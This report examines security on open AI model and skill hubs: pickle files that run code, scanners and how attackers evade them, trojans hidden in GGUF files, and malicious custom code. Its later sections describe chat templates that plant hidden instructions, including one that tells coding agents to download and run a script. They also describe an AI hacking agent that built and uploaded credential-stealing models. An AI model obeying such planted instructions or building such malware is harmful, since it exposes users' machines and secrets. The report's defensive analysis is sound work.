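# Security and trust on open platforms for sharing AI models and agent skills

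## What open model-sharing platforms are and what their users rely on

An open model-sharing platform, or hub, is a website where people publish AI models, datasets or related software for others to download. Hugging Face runs the largest one for models. A model is mostly a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers produced by training. ClawHub is a similar platform for skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that give an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself) a new ability. Almost anyone can open an account on either hub and publish, and anyone can run what a stranger has published, often with a line or two of code. Most measures that would make this safer would also make it less open, so each has to be judged by how much security it adds and how much openness it removes.

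In September 2026, Jensen Huang said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it. Huang heads Nvidia, the chip maker that had just agreed to buy Hugging Face. His dataset and application figures look out of date, because Hugging Face's own autumn count, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), was 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. In the first ten months of the year, the hub gained about 2 million repositories (folders of files that users publish under one name), or some 6,600 a day. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

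### From upload to use

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba publishes its language model Qwen3.8-27B from an account called Qwen. Its team uploads a repository with the weights, a settings file that describes the model's structure, and some documentation, and the hub lists it as Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. Users tell whose model it is by the namespace, the part before the slash. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 7.52 million downloads and 18,600 likes for the model.

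Someone who has never dealt with Alibaba can run the model with a short program. The program uses transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, and passes the text "Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B" to one of its loading functions. The library downloads the files under that name from the hub to the local disk, reads the settings, builds the model and fills in the weights. The user never has to open a file. Unless they pin the download to one exact version of the repository, the same line of code may fetch different files next month.

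A stranger's upload can do harm at four places along this path:

1. The weight file. Some formats hold only numbers and descriptions. Others, above all Python's pickle format, can carry program code that runs when the loader opens the file.
2. The accompanying code. Many recent models do not work without it, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026). Early neural networks consisted of standard layers that a settings file could describe. A researcher who invents a new way to encode the order of words has to ship the Python that does it, or every user must rewrite it by hand. Transformers runs such files if the user sets the option trust_remote_code=True, and they then run with the full privileges of any other program on the machine.
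3. The name. The loading program has a piece of text to go on and nothing else. If another person gains control of that name, or registers one that looks much like it, the program fetches that person's files just as readily.
4. Text that a model or agent will obey. A repository can include a chat template, which arranges a conversation before the model receives it, and whoever writes the template can add sentences that the user never sees. An agent may also read a documentation page and act on what it finds there.

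Better file formats remove much of the danger from weights. They do nothing about names, and nothing about text.

### How skills differ from models

A skill consists of instructions and scripts, with no weights, so it contains only the kinds of content that are risky in a model repository. With many models, a user can refuse the custom code, accept only a numbers-only format and still have a working model. A skill has no equivalent harmless version, because users install it so that an agent will act on its instructions.

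A skill also starts with more access because it runs with the agent's permissions. *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that inside a company, these can include access to databases, internal networks and cloud credentials. No person has to click on a link or open a file, since the agent may pick the skill itself in the middle of a task. The article is trade journalism with an attention-grabbing headline, but it describes the mechanism correctly.

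### Concentrated trust

Nobody can inspect 3 million models, so users rely on trust signals, which are easier to check: a familiar name, a badge, a clean scan or a large download count. A hub supplies most of these signals as well as the files. The result is concentrated trust, in which a great many users depend on the same few things being sound. Those things are account identities, scan results, popularity rankings and the hub's own servers, and each can fail while the other three hold.

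Account identities come first because much of what users rely on depends on them. Siddiq and colleagues consider an attack in which someone takes over a respected publisher's account. The harmful files then appear under the publisher's name, with its badge and download history, and users are more willing to enable trust_remote_code for a source they know.

Users also often rely on an account other than the original developer's. On the Hugging Face ranking page in October, a new model, RecursiveSI/flint, had 14,000 downloads, while a version from a different account, unsloth/flint-GGUF, had 178,000. (GGUF is a single-file format for running models on personal computers.) This seems to be common. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of the platform, reported that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and described individuals and small groups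 who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Someone who thinks they are trusting a well-known laboratory may be trusting one of these intermediaries instead.

Scan results depend on even fewer parties. Hugging Face uses outside security firms for some of its scanning, which checks uploads for signs of malicious code. One of these firms, Protect AI, had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). If its scanner can't detect a certain kind of malicious code, everyone who relies on that scanner is exposed to it.

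Users can also fail to act on a correct warning. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged and searched for their names on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions in total. One flagged model, a small text classifier with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories. These mentions don't prove that anybody ran the models, and a model can be flagged even if its uploader meant no harm. Still, the recurring patterns that the team extracted from 1,156 of the Python files included no step that verified where a model came from or checked it before use.

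Popularity rankings steer users towards a tiny part of the hub. Hugging Face calculated that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Later figures, in theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, have 1.5% of repositories taking 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime. (The spring review had put that last share at only about half, so the size of the neglected tail is uncertain.)

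Download counts are a reasonable measure of use, and Lambert and Brand (2026) rely on them, among other data, to track which open language models people adopt. But they are weak evidence of safety, because they don't show whether anyone has inspected a model's files. Automated systems also inflate the counts by fetching the same small models repeatedly. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a years-old model that converts sentences into numbers for search, collected about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Likes measure something different, since theCUBE Research found only one repository in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads, but they don't show whether anyone has inspected the files either.

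The hub's own servers are the least visible of the four. Users count on them to deliver the files that the publisher uploaded and to keep passwords and access keys secret. Hugging Face also runs strangers' code in Spaces, small web applications that let people try a model in a browser. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face and two other platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. They detected backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access, in 27 of the applications, or roughly one in 36,000. But some backdoors had been there for over a year and had spread as other users duplicated the application.

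The more worrying results concern the platforms themselves. Hugging Face formed each application's web address by turning the slash in its name into a hyphen, so user/app-name and user-app/name had the same address. Gu and colleagues also flagged 936 applications that may have leaked their developers' keys through logs anyone could read, even though the developers had stored the keys the way the platforms recommend. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many leaks. The researchers also cite an older flaw in an official Hugging Face service for converting models that let attackers pose as the conversion bot. Users can't protect themselves against faults like these by choosing publishers carefully. The team also tested several known ways for one application to break into another, and found no such weakness on any of the three platforms.

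### What concentration gives back

A hub's large audience and concentrated downloads make it an attractive target, but also a convenient place to defend. If 200 models account for half of all downloads, an attacker who takes over one of them reaches a very large number of machines, while a team that checks all 200 carefully has covered half of what people download. One scan at the hub also serves millions of users, most of whom would never run their own.

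Removing a model from a hub is more effective than posting a warning, because programs fetch models by name. Once the hub takes a repository down, every later request for it fails, including requests from people who never read security news. A takedown does not delete copies already on users' disks, and models also spread through other projects. Nguyen and colleagues traced the flagged models into 419 further models trained from them, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications.

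So concentration probably helps against crude, repeated attacks that a scanner can recognise, but it hurts when the scanner, a famous account or the hub itself fails. It does little for the thousands of repositories that arrive each day with no history.

### The older registries: npm and PyPI

Programmers have long accepted this trade-off. The registries npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, let anyone publish a package of code that other people's tools download and run automatically. The Next Web argues that the AI hubs copied this design along with the habit of treating popular packages as safe. Among the incidents it lists from 2026, attackers controlled a command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden on npm for 90 minutes in April, and days later they controlled PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for training models, for 42 minutes. Both were genuine, well-known packages,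 so checking the name and popularity would have reassured a user. Attackers can do harm in so little time because so many machines download packages unattended.

The comparison with packages has limits. Someone who installs a package knows it is a program and can usually read its source. A model's weights are numbers that no one can read in that way, and it is easy to think of a model as mere data. Models in the pickle format can run harmful code when they are loaded, but npm packages can also run scripts as soon as they are installed. The Next Web therefore goes too far in concluding that pickle models are inherently more dangerous because nobody can inspect the code before it runs. Record-keeping is a firmer difference. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, which makes it hard to work out who is affected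 when a widely reused model turns out to be bad.

### The case for open uploading

A hub could avoid many of these problems by admitting only publishers it knows. The case for letting anyone publish is partly scientific. When researchers publish a model's weights, others can repeat an experiment on the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it only rents out. At the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, 凤凰网 reported, citing Hugging Face's figures. The files are also large. Ai2, a research institute that releases its data along with its models, has nearly two petabytes (about 2 million gigabytes) of storage on Hugging Face (Ai2, 2026).

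Another argument for open models is that small teams can start cheaply. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease using a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission," writes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. The last argument is that the public can inspect open models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability and control among the reasons people choose them.

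Much of this, however, supports open downloading rather than open uploading. The cassava farmers only need to download a model, and a research institute like Ai2 would pass any identity check a hub required. The people who depend on open uploading are those with no institution behind them, such as the hobbyist who converts a new model for home computers within days of its release. They are also the hardest to vet, and stricter rules on who can upload would mainly burden them. Independent developers as a group account for that 39% of downloads. Siddiq and colleagues consider the alternative, checking every upload by hand, impractical because thousands of new models are uploaded each day.

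Outsiders can also inspect the files that attackers upload. Gu and colleagues were able to search almost a million applications because the platforms had left them public, and so found backdoors that had been there for more than a year.

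## Model files that run code when opened: pickle attacks and scanners

Most of the malicious models that security firms have found on Hugging Face carry the attack in the weight file, and most of those files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data to disk and reading it back. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long used pickle to save weights by default, so a format that can run code became a normal way to share models.

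### How opening a file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* gives an example of a harmless file, in which someone saves one sentence to share with a friend. Two of its five instructions describe the file itself, one supplies the sentence, one keeps it in memory and one tells Python to stop.

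Python may need a particular function to rebuild an object that is more complex than a sentence. The pickle format therefore has one instruction that fetches a function by name from the software on the user's computer, and another that calls the function with values from the file. Whoever writes the file chooses the function and the values. A pickle file can't contain a new function, but it can carry a program as text and call one of Python's built-in functions to run it.

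In a later example from the same page, someone adds instructions like these to a file that holds another friendly sentence. The friend who opens it sees a line announcing that they have been hacked, followed by the sentence they expected. The added code only prints a message, but it could have silently copied the friend's passwords instead, and the expected sentence would still have appeared. Similarly, a model that loads and works normally may have run hostile code while loading.

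Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and look for the names of functions that could be dangerous.

### The malicious uploads of 2024

JFrog, which sells software security tools, scans new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful payloads (the part of a malicious file that does the attacker's work). About 95% of the models JFrog flagged were PyTorch models, according to DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

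The best-known of them came from a new account called baller423, in a repository named goober2. When a user loaded the model, it opened a reverse shell, which connected the user's computer to a remote machine and waited for commands from it. That machine's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network. Soon after the repository came down, JFrog found the same payload, with different addresses, in other models. One of them, star23/baller13, had a warning on its page not to download it.

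The notice and the research network suggest that researchers were testing what they could upload without being stopped. JFrog tried to learn the uploader's intent by setting up a decoy computer with fake secrets and letting it connect to the attacker's server. The decoy stayed connected for a day but received no commands. But a researcher who only wants to prove that a model can run code can make it open the calculator, as several other uploaders did. A working reverse shell exposes real users whatever its author intended. Users reported another star23 model as malicious, and Hugging Face then blocked it.

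Other searches also found few malicious models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one academic team that found 91 among some 760,000 models on Hugging Face, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793. These counts include only what the detectors could recognise, so the true numbers may be higher. JFrog's team had uploaded a test model that ran code without triggering Hugging Face's scanner.

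### nullifAI: a broken file that still worked

In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two repositories with malicious files that the hub's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Both contained PyTorch models with a reverse shell at the start of the pickle data. The models used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, and the pickle data was damaged a little way after the payload. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI.

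The damage mattered because Python carries out a pickle file's instructions one by one, without checking the file first. In this case it would run the payload, reach the damaged part and stop with an error. The user would see that the model had failed to load, and might well assume that the download had gone wrong.

Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, first checked that a file was valid and only then looked for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that wrote a line of text to the disk, one intact and one slightly damaged. Picklescan warned about the intact file. On the damaged one, it reported an error and missed the dangerous function, although Python ran the code in both.

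A scanner has to interpret a file the same way as the software that will load it, because attackers can use any difference between the two to hide malicious code. Picklescan had another weakness because it relied on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at the security firm Checkmarx had already found unlisted functions that could run code.

These files were probably not much of a threat. They didn't imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. Because of their unusual compression, PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs reported the files on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and updated Picklescan to find threats in broken files, but the scanner still relied on a list of functions to look for.

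### The layers Hugging Face added

ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them and make them as safe as possible. It chose to allow them, and over several years it built up these checks:

1. Malware scanning. Every file goes through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time its owner uploads a change. When Hugging Face wrote its pickle documentation, ClamAV didn't cover pickle attacks. Cisco has since extended it to detect malicious code in common model formats.
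2. Pickle scanning. The hub lists the functions that a pickle file would fetch, shows them next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face had an internal tool for this and then joined forces with the open-source Picklescan project.
3. Secrets scanning, which looks for sensitive information such as access keys in the uploaded files. This mainly protects publishers from their own mistakes, and does little for people who download a malicious model.
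4. Outside scanners. Protect AI's Guardian arrived in October 2024 and JFrog's scanner in March 2025. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, announced that its results would appear on the hub's file pages too.

Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a weight format that holds no instructions to run, and has encouraged publishers to use it instead of pickle.

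General antivirus programs are poor at detecting malicious model files, so having more scanners helps less than one might expect. Pradhan and colleagues list how the hub's scanners handled four demonstration models, three of which used attacks that other researchers had already published. ClamAV flagged none of the four, and VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of 77 engines detected.

All these scanners label files, and Hugging Face describes no automatic blocking in its documentation. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, visitors to a repository with an unsafe file see a warning, and the hub advises the owner to delete the file. That advice helps an honest owner with an infected computer, but not if the owner is the attacker. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face does take repositories down, as it did with nullifAI,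 but in the known cases it acted after somebody reported them.

Protect AI and JFrog sell products that automatically stop an organisation's computers from downloading models flagged as dangerous. The free public service gives users information about a model and lets them decide whether to download it.

Users may never see that information, because the labels are on web pages and most programs fetch models by name. In an early report on its scanning, Protect AI noted that a program could load a flagged model without any warning. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that this was still true. They recommended that the hub's download function warn people or ask for approval before it fetches a flagged model. Programmers who use npm and PyPI already have tools that check their projects against lists of known vulnerabilities.

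### What a flag means

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 1, 2025, and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per flagged model. If each of those models has its own repository, about 3.7% of the scanned repositories had at least one issue.

The 51,700 models were not necessarily all malicious, because Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent". It does this because attackers can disguise a payload as ordinary code. The company's public database labels models as safe, suspicious or unsafe, and anyone can dispute a finding, as Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains.

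JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. One was a test file whose name indicated that it was benign. A frequent cause was a Python function called getattr, which looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but many image-recognition models use it for routine work.

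Models built with TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, can include a Lambda layer, which may contain any Python code. Scanners marked every model with such a layer as suspicious without examining the code inside. More than 28,000 models on the hub carried the "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. People who see the label that often will probably learn to ignore it.

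The existing scanners also missed real threats. JFrog found one model labeled "safe" that fetched and opened a second, malicious model from another repository as it loaded. In a press release, JFrog reported 25 malicious models that other scanners had not identified.

JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time, so it had an interest in making the others look bad. Part of the 96% also depends on what counts as a false alarm. JFrog counts a flagged model as a false alarm if the code in it is harmless, while Protect AI considers the finding correct because the file could do harm. Hugging Face seems to have partly accepted JFrog's view. *Third-party scanner*, its documentation page on JFrog's tool, says that code in model weights is "not always malicious".

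Protect AI's stricter rule is harder to evade, and it makes sense for a bank that can do without models that have code in their weights. It is less useful to someone choosing among thousands of models, because nearly all the warnings they see will be about harmless files. False alarms would do much more harm if the hub blocked files automatically.

### Testing the scanners: ShadowPickle

Pradhan and colleagues published a larger test in July 2026. They took 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face and inserted malicious code into each with three different techniques, producing 3,000 malicious models. They checked that every model still loaded and that its payload worked. For comparison, they used 3,000 other popular models they assumed were harmless. They then ran five open-source tools on all 6,000.

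Picklescan and ModelScan, the open-source relative of Protect AI's scanner, look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, accepts only functions on a list of safe ones. A programmer can apply that list with a single line of code, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). PyTorch's restricted loader also uses a list of safe functions. ModelTracer opens the file and monitors what it does.

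| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | List of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of safe functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of safe functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Opens the file and watches | 2,681 | 0 |

Across all 15,000 tests of malicious models, the tools missed 48.5%. That average is a poor guide to any single tool, because two caught nothing and one, Fickling, caught everything. Fickling's perfect score is of little practical use, because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. Picklescan and ModelScan flagged no harmless models, partly because the researchers had left out any model that Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged.

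The same two tools each caught 84 of 85 malicious models from an earlier collection, most of which used well-known functions. A list of dangerous functions works well against attacks its maintainers have seen before, but an attacker can run the same free scanner and keep changing a file until it passes.

The team also tested the hubs themselves, but with only a few samples, because uploading thousands of malicious models would have been dangerous. On Hugging Face, none of the five scanners flagged the most evasive technique. The hub's version of Picklescan flagged the other two as suspicious, because it also uses a list of safe functions. Picklescan's zero in the table therefore understates Hugging Face's protection. The team's claim that the attack evaded four hubs is weaker than it sounds, because GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG never scanned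 the upload.

The attacks also need the victim's help. All three techniques depend on code in packages or extra files that the victim must download in addition to the weight file. The most evasive one works only if the victim first installs a package that the attacker has prepared. By then the attacker's code is already on the computer, so the model file adds fairly little. Of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, the team found that only 31 included a file listing packages to install. The other two techniques require the victim to switch off PyTorch's restricted loader. Some legitimate publishers ask users to do this, including Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition models.

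ModelTracer had the best balance in the test. But it has to open every file on an isolated machine, which takes more computing power than reading the file. It also records only what a file does during the scan, and a payload can stay inactive if it detects a test environment. For a hub that receives thousands of repositories a day, this kind of scan may be more realistic as a second check on suspicious files.

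### How programs load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how other people's code loads the flagged models. They found 533 places where a program loaded a model with a flagged pickle-type problem in a way that could trigger the problem. In 261 of these, the programmer had left out or turned off an available protective setting. In the other 272, the programmer had used a convenient loading function that lacks such safeguards.

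Leaving the setting out is less serious than turning it off, because recent versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader by default. Some of the 261 would therefore be safe with a recent version and unsafe with an old one. "Flagged" is also a broad category here. The flagged model that the team found most often, with 976 mentions in 350 code repositories, was a tiny test model that belongs to Hugging Face.

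The problem persists in models that people build from flagged ones. Other users had trained 24 models from the popular text classifier that Protect AI had flagged. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the rest had kept the old format. Most had not been scanned, but several of the scanned ones had triggered warnings about pickle. A label on the original model does not carry over to models trained from it, so each one needs its own scan.

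### Better lists or a different format

A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and descriptions of their size and type. It has no instructions that could fetch or call a function, so a scanner doesn't have to work out whether the author intended harm. Trail of Bits audited the format in a project with two AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI.

The change reduces openness only slightly. Anyone can still publish a model without an identity check or a wait for approval, and most models lose nothing in the conversion because their weights are only numbers. Safetensors can't hold the program that turns those numbers into a working model. That program has to come from a library or from custom code in the repository, and attackers have turned to custom code and to newer formats such as GGUF, as the malware cases of November 2026 showed.

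Even so, pickle has not gone away. In its documentation Hugging Face answers the advice not to use pickle by saying that it "isn't going anywhere soon". There are several reasons for this:

- Pickle can save almost any Python object, and some libraries rely on that. In an earlier test that Pradhan and colleagues cite, PyTorch's restricted loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions that weren't on its list.
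- Old repositories stay online, and their owners may have moved on. Programs that ask for the old files by name would stop working if the hub deleted them.
- Developers have habits. ReversingLabs puts the format's survival down to people who prefer convenience to security.
- Conversion has risks of its own, because a program usually has to open the old file to convert it. HiddenLayer, a security startup, exposed the flaw in Hugging Face's conversion bot with a malicious PyTorch model.

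For models still stored in pickle, a list of safe functions is a better defence than a list of dangerous ones, if it is well maintained. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader both use lists of safe functions, but Fickling flagged 2,834 harmless models and PyTorch's loader flagged 54. The functions that Fickling flagged most often were all on PyTorch's list, so most of Fickling's false alarms occurred because its list was too short for ordinary models. Even a good list fails if an attacker can tamper with the software on the list. PyTorch's loader caught only 39 of the 1,000 models that used ShadowPickle's most evasive technique.

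Scanning for dangerous functions is still worth doing, since it adds almost no work for honest publishers and stops attackers who reuse old methods. But hubs should not put most of their effort into lengthening the lists of those functions. A hub could require safetensors for new uploads whose weights are only numbers, and allow pickle as a labelled exception for libraries that need it. It could then convert the most popular old models itself, on isolated machines. Because downloads are so concentrated among popular models, this would cover most of them, as long as users' programs load the safetensors file when both formats are available.

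## Malware in newer formats and custom code: the cases of November 2026

Someone who refuses pickle files still has to download a model's settings, its chat template and, for some models, Python code. In one week of November 2026, security researchers reported three sets of malicious uploads on Hugging Face that relied mainly on these parts.

### The Malspark scan of GGUF files

Publishers usually store the weights at reduced precision in GGUF, the single-file format for personal computers, which can make a model 50–75% smaller, according to the security company Pillar Security. Users can open the file in programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama and start a chat.

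On November 26, a researcher who runs the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The report, Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), lists five repositories with malicious GGUF files, which came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at about 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious. As with the earlier searches for malicious pickle files, the true number may be higher.

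The first hiding place was the end of GGUF files, where an account called Mir2k put a complete Windows program in two models. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table that give the position of every array of weights, followed by the weights. Software that loads the file reads only those positions and ignores anything after the last one, so both models still loaded and answered questions normally.

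The hidden program was a trojan that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. In one model, Mir2k added half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a summary of the Malspark findings. The German site KIberblick notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face's malware scan is documented as covering only files under 2 GB, and many language models are bigger than that even in GGUF form.

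Hiding data this way should be easy to prevent. The standard safetensors loader already rejects files that contain anything beyond their declared weights. Hubs and programs that read GGUF files could make the same check, because the header shows where the data should end. The check would cause honest publishers very little trouble, though someone would first have to find out how many existing files contain harmless extra bytes.

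### How a chat template misleads users and agents

A program at the end of a GGUF file can't start itself. Mir2k used the chat template to get users to start it.

The template is a small program inside the GGUF file that writes out the conversation before every reply and marks who wrote each message. Programs like llama.cpp run it in a restricted environment where it can't reach the operating system, but it can still add hidden sentences to the conversation. The model receives all of this as one text and can't reliably tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one.

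Mir2k's template added an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code. If the user pasted it into a Windows command window, the line extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it. The trick could work because people often paste commands that a model suggests, but seeing the same line at the start of every answer would probably make many users suspicious.

The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the account's template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. An agent allowed to run commands without approval could do this with no person involved, if it had a suitable tool and the model followed the instruction. All three timdedid repositories held the same file, a version of a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which few people would choose for serious agent work. Düzgün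 could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Pillar Security demonstrated hidden template instructions in July 2025, and Düzgün cites later laboratory tests on 18 models. The method then appeared outside the laboratory in the November uploads to a public hub.

Safetensors doesn't solve this problem, because repositories in that format carry the same kind of template in a separate file. A template scanner would also have to judge what a sentence means, which is harder than looking up a function name. A hub could instead compare a converted model's template with the original developer's and show visitors any difference. Converters could still correct a faulty template, and users would know it had changed. ThreatRoundup advises companies to replace the embedded template with one they have reviewed.

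### Downloads, victims and the takedown

Düzgün describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims" in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download alone also did not infect a computer. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Mir2k uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with clean templates and replaced the templates on November 26. Anyone who downloaded the models before the change got the trojan without the instruction that would lead them to start it. Later users could be infected only if they were on Windows and ran the suggested line. The timdedid models, with 482 downloads, were dangerous only to people whose agents could run commands. KIberblick concludes that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

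Attackers may also inflate download counts. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions of this in May, after a malicious repository reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. But a company can download a model once and copy it to a hundred machines, so Düzgün's statement that the number of affected users can't exceed the number of downloads is not quite right.

All five repositories were still online on November 27. Faisal wrote on November 28 that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this a day later. Hugging Face must have acted on November 27 or 28, one or two days after Mir2k changed the templates. But a copy of the timdedid model was still available on November 29 from Ollama, which runs its own model library. KIberblick found that the file's digital fingerprint matched the one in the Malspark report. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads, which are not included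 in the 2,428.

Someone who had pinned the version of November 24 would not have received the new template from Mir2k's late change, but would still have had a trojan on the disk. Pinning only keeps a file the same, so somebody still has to check that the file is harmless.

### Custom code and the agent that JFrog caught

The attack that JFrog reported on November 24 used custom code. A model's settings file is plain data, but it can name Python files in the same repository for the user's software to load. The setting trust_remote_code=True lets these files run, but it doesn't let a user allow the code to build the model while forbidding it to read passwords or use the internet.

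*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, describes an attack that began with a new account and a fake version of a small Llama model. If a user allowed it, the attacker's Python ran before the library read any weights. It collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company that monitors its network might not notice the upload, because servers that run models often connect to Hugging Face.

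The attacker had put the same code into two pickle files and written a chat template that tried to escape its restricted environment. Recent versions of PyTorch block those pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template's escape. The Python files remained a threat because only the user's decision whether to run them stood in the way.

The first machine the code compromised was the attacker's own, the one on which it had been created. It ran there fourteen seconds after the upload and published the machine's secrets. They included an access key, a database password and a list of tasks, from which JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person who directed it.

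About five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new user name. It had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The harmful code was ordinary Python, and there was no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. Siddiq and colleagues had already found this gap when they ran ClamAV, Picklescan and two similar tools on repositories with custom code. The tools reported nothing in the code that would run during loading, because they mainly look for malicious content inside model files.

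Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were models containing malicious code. Nine were broken test uploads, and the other two were apparently for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim. The quick takedown probably helped, but an agent that can produce a new version within hours makes it easy to try again from another account.

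### How common custom code is

In their January 2026 study, Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The total across five hubs was about 45,000. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with such code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Nearly two-thirds were for text generation.

A user who never allows custom code can still choose from over 98% of the hub. Refusing it limits people more if they want the newest designs. The team's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. The 1.74% figure may somewhat overstate how many repositories need custom code, because the researchers counted any repository with a certain tag or certain file names.

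The team then examined the code that could run during loading with four tools, which look for weaknesses or known malicious patterns.

| Tool | Hugging Face repositories flagged, of 36,697 | What most findings were about |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | A minor fault in how programs check for errors |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe ways of loading saved data |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing |
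| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | Resemblance to a 3D graphics file format |

These numbers overstate the problem. The minor error-checking fault made up 78% of Bandit's findings, and a single rule produced over 98% of CodeQL's. YARA is meant to recognise malware, but 83% of its matches were to the graphics format. None of these findings shows that a repository is malicious, or even that an attacker could exploit it.

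Some findings do matter. Semgrep found 494 uses of a Python function that runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 places where code downloads other files from Hugging Face unsafely, typically without pinning a version. A careful user could read and approve all the Python in such a repository, then later run it with different files downloaded from elsewhere.

Many users don't understand what they are approving. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found that some people thought trust_remote_code only let the library read descriptive information about a model, while others confused it with pinning. The team wants hubs and libraries to run untrusted code in an isolated environment by default. Researchers could then keep publishing new designs without waiting for approval, but the isolation would have to work with the user's graphics processors and data, or people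 would turn it off.

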